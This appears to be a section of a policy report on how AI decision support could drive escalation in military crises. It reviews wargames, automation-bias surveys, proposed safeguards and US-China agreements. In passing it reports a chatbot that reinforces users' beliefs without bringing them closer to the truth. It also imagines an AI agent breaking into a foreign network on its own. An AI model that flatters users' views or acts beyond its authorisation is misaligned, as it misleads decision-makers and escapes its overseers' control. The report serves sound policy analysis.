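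RAND also found that players signaled resolve by changing how much freedom their systems had to act. Such a change is a new kind of alert, and a rival may find it harder to read than dispersed missiles because satellites can't photograph it. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. But the study was exploratory and the machines were imaginary, so the rules or the people running the game must have determined how the machines behaved. The game is evidence that runaway escalation is possible, but weaker evidence that it is likely.

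*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh 2024) describes an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, which suggested that AI might slow commanders' decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh asked a group of technology and regional experts to work through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human specialists at the table. American officials, by contrast, have usually presented speed as a benefit of AI. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, said that AI could make commanders' decisions faster and more accurate.

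In the worked model, a pause like this on one side was enough to keep the alarm from growing without limit, but Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that a slower government may also lose the initiative. People would not always be so skeptical, either. One participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, and an analyst who thinks a system knows everything may hesitate to contradict it.

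The participants were experts, not the leaders who would decide how to respond to a real blockade, and the assistant was hypothetical. People who study technology may be more likely than others to ask how a program works. Chivvis and Kavanagh also had no comparison group without an assistant, so they could not measure how much time the questions took.

The two results are compatible because RAND's machines could act on their own, whereas Carnegie's assistant could act only through people who agreed with it. A forecasting system is more like the assistant, but it could still do harm. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis and speed up escalation. Chivvis and Kavanagh also expect AI to produce more information, but they think leaders would stop to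 sort through it. Leaders will probably do so only if they believe they have time.

### A weapon that misfires whatever the players choose

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has run games about AI and a crisis between the United States and China for several years. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 214 players in 48 teams, from government, the armed forces, intelligence and universities. Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis set in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia boats faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. The president ranked protecting American lives first among his priorities and avoiding escalation last.

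In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was very accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well the crew had trained with it. Neither difference measurably affected the teams' choices.

In the second move, the president used the weapon whatever the team had recommended, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then told some teams that China was seeking to escalate and others that it wanted to maintain the status quo, and this did change what the teams chose. Many teams also became more aggressive after the misfire. About 65 percent of those that had taken de-escalatory steps in the first move took aggressive ones in the second, compared with 94 percent of those that had been aggressive from the start.

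The experts therefore responded to information about the adversary's intentions but not measurably to information about the machine's reliability. This is worrying for forecasting because people might react to a forecast of attack without taking its error rate into account. However, the teams were judging a weapon, not a forecast, and each side of the comparison had only about 24 teams. A difference of 25 percentage points could have been due to chance, so accuracy may have mattered more than the results suggest.

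In the fall of 2025, the journalist Joshua Keating played a later version of the game, in which American congressional staffers and China specialists took the role of Chinese generals. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) recounts that a naval commander asked permission to turn on an AI hub that could tell friend from foe and coordinate the defenses of every ship in the region. The hub had been 95 percent accurate in tests, so in waters with 100 ships and aircraft it could misidentify about five. Keating's group turned the hub on but required a human order before it could fire. Every group in the game made the same choice and kept to it as the crisis got worse.

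The game was scripted so that the hub malfunctioned and killed American troops whatever the players chose. Schneider's games are therefore good for studying what people choose before an accident and how they react afterward, but they cannot show whether keeping a person in control would have prevented it.

### Not knowing what the rival's algorithms do

*Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, tested how people react to a rival's use of AI. In early 2023, CSIS ran two games with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. All played Green, a nuclear power whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with Green's nuclear rival, Purple. No player had an AI adviser. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that only one group learned how extensively Purple used AI.

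Purple escalated in every round, whatever the players did. The first round was a crisis without fighting. In the second, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green advisers and others. In the third, it attacked airfields, ports, satellites and early-warning radars and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

In the first round, the two groups' responses were about equally forceful on average, but the mix differed. The group that knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest type of response ten times, compared with four times in the other group. These were mostly diplomatic and intelligence measures, which the players expected Purple's software to notice. Moderately forceful moves made up 60 percent of the uninformed group's choices and 36 percent of the informed group's. The uninformed group used them partly to see how Purple would react.

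By the third round the difference was clearer. Informed players mostly chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Some saw their moves as signals to Purple's algorithms as well as to its leaders. Uninformed players made up for what they did not know about Purple by hitting back harder, though still without nuclear weapons. They argued that this was the best way to stop the crisis from growing. CSIS suggests that testing a rival's capabilities to reduce uncertainty could become a new cause of unintended escalation.

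The players also discussed part of the loop. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors toward Purple. The informed players recognized that Purple's automated warning system might be unable to tell a show of resolve from preparations for an attack. Some of the uninformed players predicted that Purple would feel pressure to deploy its own forces when it saw the extra sensors. Like Moltke in 1914, they foresaw the loop and went ahead anyway, judging the risk worth taking because they needed to see what Purple was doing. Because Purple followed a script, the game could not test their prediction.

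Informed players argued that the danger was small because governments often send out surveillance aircraft and rarely start wars, so software that has learned from past deployments should treat new ones as routine. This is a good point about the first sighting, but it does not help if the software makes the mistake in the worked model, where A counted each of B's frightened responses as fresh evidence. Even if A's software had started with a 0.1 percent chance of attack, three dispersals would have raised it to 42 percent. Players in the uninformed group saw another danger in attacking Purple's communications, because its software might then keep giving advice based on old information.

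CSIS goes too far when it says its results run counter to the idea that AI can trigger a security dilemma. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the game only compared players who knew about the rival's AI with players who didn't. Testing whether AI can trigger a security dilemma would require another group facing a rival without AI, which CSIS recommends for future games. Many comparisons found no significant difference between the groups, but this is weak evidence that there was none. With 14 or 15 players in each group, even a gap of 35 percentage points in the share choosing an option could be due to chance.

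The Carnegie experts had similar trouble reading an adversary's AI. When the scenario included intelligence that China had removed people from part of its decision-making, they could no longer tell whether a Chinese move was a leader's decision or a program's output. A government might hand control to AI on purpose to make its threats more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

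Chivvis and Kavanagh describe an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when the accident involved only a human operator. States may therefore be less forgiving of an error by an adversary's software than of the same error by one of its officers.

### ChatGPT as Russia

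*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame run by the National Security Institute at George Mason University in November 2025. Fifteen defense attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played against an older version of ChatGPT, which played Russia. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near the Arctic islands of Svalbard. In each of the game's five turns, the NATO players had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, the alliance took no joint action.

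The prompt told the model to weigh Russia's priorities and the influence of its institutions, and penalized it for risking NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or instability at home. The model kept up steady pressure without starting open fighting. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged video that made Norway look like the aggressor, and sent underwater craft that Russia could deny owning.

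This split the NATO players. Some wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. Some also said the model's fast replies kept them under constant pressure. That resembles the RAND result, although here the fast side only had to write text, while the slow side had to get twelve countries to agree.

The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the mixture of pressure and deniability realistic, but several thought the model was too calm. It never made a nuclear threat, and it took none of the sudden, disproportionate risks they associated with the Kremlin. The penalty in the prompt probably contributed to this. Participants also complained that the model did not explain its choices well enough for them to interpret Russia's intentions. It made factual errors too. For example, it justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a maritime safety convention that,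 as the Latvian attaché pointed out, does not provide for such zones.

Wolfe thinks AI systems can be used to assess how an adversary might respond in a crisis, but the game gives a reason for caution. Participants noticed that the model seemed to keep up the pressure whatever NATO did. Wolfe attributes this to the prompt, which let NATO's actions change the model's priorities only slightly. A headquarters that used the same model to forecast Russia's behavior might conclude that restraint was useless, even though that result came from the prompt. It might also be unprepared for a nuclear threat. Nobody played Russia in a parallel game, and the experts could judge only whether the model's behavior seemed plausible.

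An earlier game at the institute compared people and AI more directly. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes how, in December 2023, a group of people and an AI model each played the American National Security Council in a Taiwan crisis. The same human team played China and responded to each of them separately. The people repeatedly escalated and showed they were willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively. An AI adviser might therefore have urged restraint on these players. But the institute also had concerns about the model's reliability, and models that play nuclear crises against each other have often played aggressively.

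### Who gives way to the machine

Whether an AI adviser is calm or alarmist matters only if people listen to it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured how often people change their minds when a machine advises them. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In each real round, they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or completely obscured aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

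The researchers also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The share of people who changed their answer after advice from the AI rose as background scores increased, then fell at higher scores.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
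| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn connect this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In the simple averages, reliance peaked among respondents with about the typical level of AI background. The drop in reliance among the most knowledgeable is less certain, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

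The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Respondents also had good reason to want help, since in practice rounds they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than tossing a coin. Those who got all five right changed their answers about 18 percent of the time after advice from the AI, compared with more than 25 percent of the time for those who got none right. These rates seem to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. If so, the rates were considerably higher when the AI disagreed with the person.

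Telling people that the algorithm had been extensively tested, rather than that testing was still under way, raised the rate by less than two percentage points. In Schneider's game, information about the weapon's accuracy had no measurable effect. The Carnegie experts demanded to know how their assistant worked, but these results suggest that such information may have little effect on people's decisions.

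An analyst may spend an hour talking to a chatbot, rather than receiving a single suggestion as in an aircraft-identification task. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes two relevant studies from early 2026. In January, researchers at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. The users relied on the model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

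In February a Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot, with its default settings, tended to reinforce what users already believed, making them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Agreement from a chatbot that would probably agree either way is weak evidence, like B's second dispersal in the worked model. But a commander who already suspects an attack may sharply raise the estimated probability of one if they take the chatbot's agreement for an independent opinion.

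Defense One reports little sign that the Pentagon is tracking such effects among its own users. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, says that text from a language model hides clues about who wrote it that readers would otherwise use to judge it.

### From a conference room to a real crisis

The survey results apply best to junior staff. Horowitz and Kahn chose a task that fairly low-ranking personnel would do, and argued that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The results apply less well to a president deciding whether to disperse bombers, who has more than ten seconds to decide, more advisers and far more to lose.

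Wargames come closer to that situation. An article in War on the Rocks argues that they may be more realistic than surveys because players' decisions have consequences, and that much of their value comes from showing how and why people decide. If so, the reasons the CSIS players gave for hitting back harder may be more useful than the number who did so. Differences between randomly chosen groups are also more likely to carry over to real crises than the overall level of aggression, which depends heavily on the script.

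Real leaders could be more cautious than players, because nobody dies in a wargame and players don't have to defend their decisions to the public. Real leaders could also be more tired and frightened, and less able to question what they read. The Carnegie experts knew the assistant was an AI, so they could ask about it, unlike the commanders who acted on the false report about the Chinese ship in 2026.

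The evidence is weakest on how the other side would react. Americans played China's generals in Keating's game. Purple followed a script, and ChatGPT played Russia. CSIS wanted more players from outside the United States in future games. None of these studies compared people who received an AI forecast of an attack with people who received the same intelligence without the forecast, and none had real Chinese or Russian officials respond to what the players did.

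## Proposals to keep forecasts from driving a crisis

Researchers and governments have proposed changes to the forecasts, to the decision to raise the alert level, and to what the two sides tell each other. Few of these changes have been tested in a real crisis, so the evidence for them comes mostly from older cases, wargames and calculations. Most of the proposals would slow or weaken the response to a genuine attack.

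### Correcting the forecast

The simplest correction is to give the software a record of its own side's alerts. In the worked model, this cut A's estimate after B's second dispersal from 81 percent to 35 percent, assuming that a frightened but peaceful B would disperse missiles 80 percent of the time. Nobody knows the true rate, but a rough guess is good enough. Assuming a rate of 50 percent would give an estimate of 46 percent, and assuming 95 percent would give 31 percent. All three estimates are well below the 60 percent at which striking first began to look better than waiting.

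Secrecy is the main obstacle, because the record would have to include operations that commanders may hide from their own analysts. In the early 1980s, an analyst who did not know that American ships and aircraft were probing Soviet borders would have struggled to explain why Soviet leaders were nervous. No armed force is publicly known to have built this correction into a warning system.

A conditional forecast would show commanders the chance of attack under each response open to them. In the worked model, that chance was 35 percent if A did nothing and about 41 percent if it went on alert. A's best choice also depends on how much damage an alert would prevent. Suppose an attack does 100 units of damage to unprepared forces and 70 to forces on alert. The expected loss is then 35 units without an alert and about 29 with one, so A should go on alert even though this makes an attack more likely.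 If an alert cut the damage only to 90 units, the expected loss with an alert would be about 37, and A should hold back.

Conditional forecasts are hard to check, because a government takes only one course and never learns what would have followed from another. Elbaum and Panter's experiment comes closest to a test. In it, a small language model escalated less when told to consider its adversaries' responses. Human commanders might respond differently.

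Forecasts could also include how rare attacks are and other explanations for what the adversary is doing. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed something similar in 1990, after studying how American agencies had misjudged Soviet fear. Israel's experience in October 1973 supports the idea, since its leaders received a single estimate that left out disagreement among the analysts. However, a report full of alternatives is harder to act on, and leaders who would rather wait can use those alternatives to justify waiting.

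CSET recommends that armed forces require these systems to provide measures of confidence and to have safeguards that detect tampering. People may ignore the confidence measures. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, telling people that an algorithm had passed extensive testing barely changed how often they followed it. CSET warns that commanders who discover tampering when war seems imminent may doubt that their other capabilities will survive, and escalate deliberately. It also notes that making AI more robust against one kind of failure tends to reduce its performance in other ways.

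Labeling which claims came from AI would take much less effort. A label might have prompted someone to check the report on the Chinese ship's cargo before any aircraft took off. But if nearly every report carried the label, readers would soon stop noticing it.

### Slowing the decision

Armed forces could require a pause between a forecast of attack and any alert step that the other side can see. The risk of pausing depends on how soon the attack might come. Suppose A's forecast gives a 35 percent chance of attack in the next 96 hours, with every hour equally likely. The chance of attack during a 12-hour pause is then about 4.4 percent. Under the damage figures above, being caught unprepared adds 30 units, so the pause adds about 1.3 units of expected damage.

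The benefit is that A may discover its mistake. If an alert would frighten one in ten peaceful adversaries into attacking, and checks during the pause would prevent half of the needless alerts, the pause saves 2.3 units and is therefore worthwhile. But if the forecast covered only 24 hours, the same pause would add more than 5 units of loss, so a rule that set the same pause length for every warning would work badly.

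The historical evidence on whether pausing helps is mixed. Officials who rechecked the cargo report in 2026 called off the boarding, but Egypt ignored the results of General Fawzi's inspection in May 1967. A pause helps only if leaders are willing to act on what they learn. Ukraine's army commander thinks waiting seriously harmed his country in 2022.

Governments could also require independent evidence before taking any visible step. Egypt received the false warning of 1967 through three channels, but all three led back to Moscow. Two AI systems could likewise agree only because they used the same intercepts. The most useful evidence would be of actions that a state is unlikely to take out of fear alone, such as Russia's planning for a new political order in Ukraine.

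While commanders look for such evidence, they can redirect satellites, as American analysts did after warnings from Raven Sentry, without giving the adversary anything to react to. However, measures the adversary cannot see do not deter it. If it is ambitious and sees no response, it may think it has achieved surprise. It will also know which evidence to hide if it knows the rule.

To counter automation bias, CSET suggests teaching senior decision-makers about the flaws of AI and involving them in testing the systems they will rely on. That takes time from very busy people, and a short course might make things worse, since people with a little background in AI relied on it most in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. But the survey compared different people and did not train anyone, so learning about AI may not have caused their greater reliance. An officer trained to distrust the software may also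 dismiss a correct warning.

### Hotlines, notices and limits on alerts

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline costs little and lets one side ask why the other's launchers have moved. Its value depends on who answers and what they know. Russia's negotiator with Ukraine, for example, probably gave sincere assurances before the invasion because nobody had told him the plan.

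Governments also stop talking to show displeasure. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China and the United States last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China chose not to continue because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan. The two would most need to talk during a crisis over Taiwan. One remedy, proposed in the title of Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), is to make contact routine before anything goes wrong.

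Advance notice of exercises and launches can prevent misreadings. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Such arrangements can still fail if the notice isn't passed on. Norway gave notice of a rocket launch in 1995, but it apparently never reached Russia's radar operators.

An attacker can also announce a fake exercise, so advance notice should be only partly reassuring. Suppose B announces 90 percent of its large troop movements in advance when it is peaceful and 60 percent when it is planning an attack. If B is equally likely to move troops in either case, an announced movement should lower A's estimate of the chance of attack from 5 percent to about 3 percent, while an unannounced movement should raise it to about 17 percent. A notice system therefore makes honest exercises only slightly less alarming,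 but a lost or forgotten notice could cause real fear.

Limits on alert moves would go further. The two sides might promise to keep certain units away from a border, or not to load nuclear weapons onto bombers during a crisis. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps, but the Cold War was ending, so these steps are poor evidence that limits would hold under pressure.

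Some limits would make a first strike more tempting. A promise to keep missile launchers in their garrisons, for example, would prevent alarming movements but leave the missiles easy to destroy. It would be safer to restrict steps that bring forces closer to firing but don't make them harder to hit. Even then, the side that honored the limit would be less ready if the other broke it.

### What governments have agreed

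| Date | Agreement | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 61 states support human control of actions that inform or carry out decisions on nuclear use | Not binding |
| November 2024 | The United States and China agree that people should control decisions on nuclear use | Does not cover forecasts or alerts |
| September 2026 | The United States and China plan a channel for AI incidents and a memorandum on military crisis communication | Few details |
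| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree that people must be involved in major military actions | No joint text |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and the United States agree to discuss nuclear risks | No specific steps |

*Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes the two agreements of 2024, one from a summit on military AI in Seoul and the other from a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. In 2025 the UN General Assembly also passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, but its resolutions do not bind governments.

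Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced plans for a US-China channel for AI-related incidents and a memorandum on crisis communication between the two countries' armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the governments intended to sign the memorandum "as soon as possible".

American and Chinese officers met in Washington on November 2 and 3. They discussed additional channels for managing a crisis, according to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) quotes China's defense ministry on avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation." Neither account mentions a signed memorandum.

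The AI channel seems to be meant for warnings about models that malfunction. The statements from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refer only to "incidents" and do not mention military use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

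This arrangement would have been useful if, for example, an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese network on its own. It is poorly suited to the forecasting loop because A's software in the worked model ran as its engineers intended, so A's officers would have had no incident to report. If they discovered the error during a crisis, they might not want to tell their rival that their warning system had failed.

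Bessent described a broader understanding on November 20, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* that the governments had released no joint text and had not explained how they would enforce the understanding. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later they still had not said how it would work.

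Competition makes it difficult for the United States and China to make more detailed promises. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also praised AI as a way to compete (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

### People give every order in the loop

Two governments could keep all these promises of human control and still frighten each other into war. In the worked model, an officer reads the 81 percent forecast, a minister orders an alert, and a general on the other side sends out more launchers. People make all these decisions, just as they made every decision that sent American aircraft toward the Chinese ship in 2026.

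The Seoul document comes closest to covering forecasts, because it asks for human control of actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States uses the same phrase in its nuclear guidance. A forecast of attack informs such a decision, but having an officer check the forecast and pass it on would probably count as human involvement. The wording also doesn't cover decisions short of nuclear use, such as dispersing aircraft.

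Erskine and Miller call this part of a regulatory blind spot. Negotiators have concentrated on weapons and targeting software, where the link to killing is plain. Software that advises leaders on whether to go to war looks less harmful and also has civilian uses. Governments debate war in secret and are reluctant to accept limits on how they decide. Erskine and Miller see some progress in the Seoul document's mention of miscalculation and escalation, and in the General Assembly's December 2024 request for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons.

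Governments could promise not to raise a nuclear alert on the strength of an AI assessment alone. That would address the right step, but outsiders could not verify it, because a satellite can show that bombers have moved but not why. CSET makes the more modest suggestion that the United States explain the safeguards on its decision-support systems and encourage China to take similar precautions. The explanation would have to be fairly general, because too much detail would help an adversary deceive the software.

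### The case for AI as a calming influence

Frightened and overconfident people caused much of the trouble in the older cases. Joffre misread a delayed telegram as proof of secret German preparations, and KGB officers in London sent Moscow alarming reports that they themselves did not believe. The political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI's "detached and unemotional analysis" could help leaders understand an adversary and give them more room for restraint. Software can describe how a crisis looks from the other capital, which an adviser with angry colleagues and a career to protect may find hard to do. Robert Peters argued in August 2026 that AI could also help leaders understand how a crisis escalates.

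This kind of help might have mattered in November 1983. Perroots recommended leaving American forces as they were, but he acted on instinct. An assessment that Soviet crews might be arming their aircraft out of fear would have given him a reason for that recommendation, and might have persuaded a less steady officer to make it too.

There are some encouraging signs that AI can help limit escalation. In the National Security Institute's game of December 2023, an AI model played defensively while people in the same position repeatedly escalated. In one of Payne's games, Claude treated a false warning of attack as suspect and pulled its forces back. During a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, analysts reportedly used software to clarify what was happening at Pakistani military bases, which reduced the risk that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

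AI may also prevent false missile warnings. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other systems could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect when a sensor is producing strange data. A heat comparison might have helped Petrov's crew recognize that the suspected launches were sunlight on clouds.

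The Pakistani example and the missile software support a narrower claim than Holmes and Wheeler's. Both concern what an object is or what a unit is doing, which analysts can check. If Pakistan had really sent out its launchers, a clearer picture would have confirmed the movement but not whether Pakistan was acting out of fear or ambition. It is also hard to know whether anyone would have misread the activity without the software.

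Detachment can also be dangerous, because leaders hold back from nuclear war partly out of horror at it. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended far fewer nuclear strikes when it reasoned in Japanese and often mentioned the millions of lives at stake.

Erskine and Miller make a more basic objection, that language models produce text because it is statistically likely, not because it is true. On this view, a persuasive account of an enemy's fears may only resemble what people usually write about enemies. Leaders who mistake it for considered judgment may defer to it too readily. Johnson similarly worries that vivid scenarios will narrow the options leaders consider. Erskine and Miller's objection is too strong if it means that the output can never be useful, since software can be tested on cases where the answer is known. But there are few cases where an enemy's intentions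 are known.

A calming assessment can also be wrong, as Israel's official estimate was in October 1973 and those of many European analysts were in February 2022. Suppose an AI adviser correctly describes 90 percent of frightened but peaceful rivals as frightened, but also describes 60 percent of rivals who are planning an attack that way. Its reassurance should lower A's estimate of the chance of an attack from 35 percent to 26, which might be enough to justify waiting for more evidence. If it also described 90 percent of the attackers as frightened, its reassurance should not change the estimate. Nobody knows how often any current system would describe attackers as frightened.
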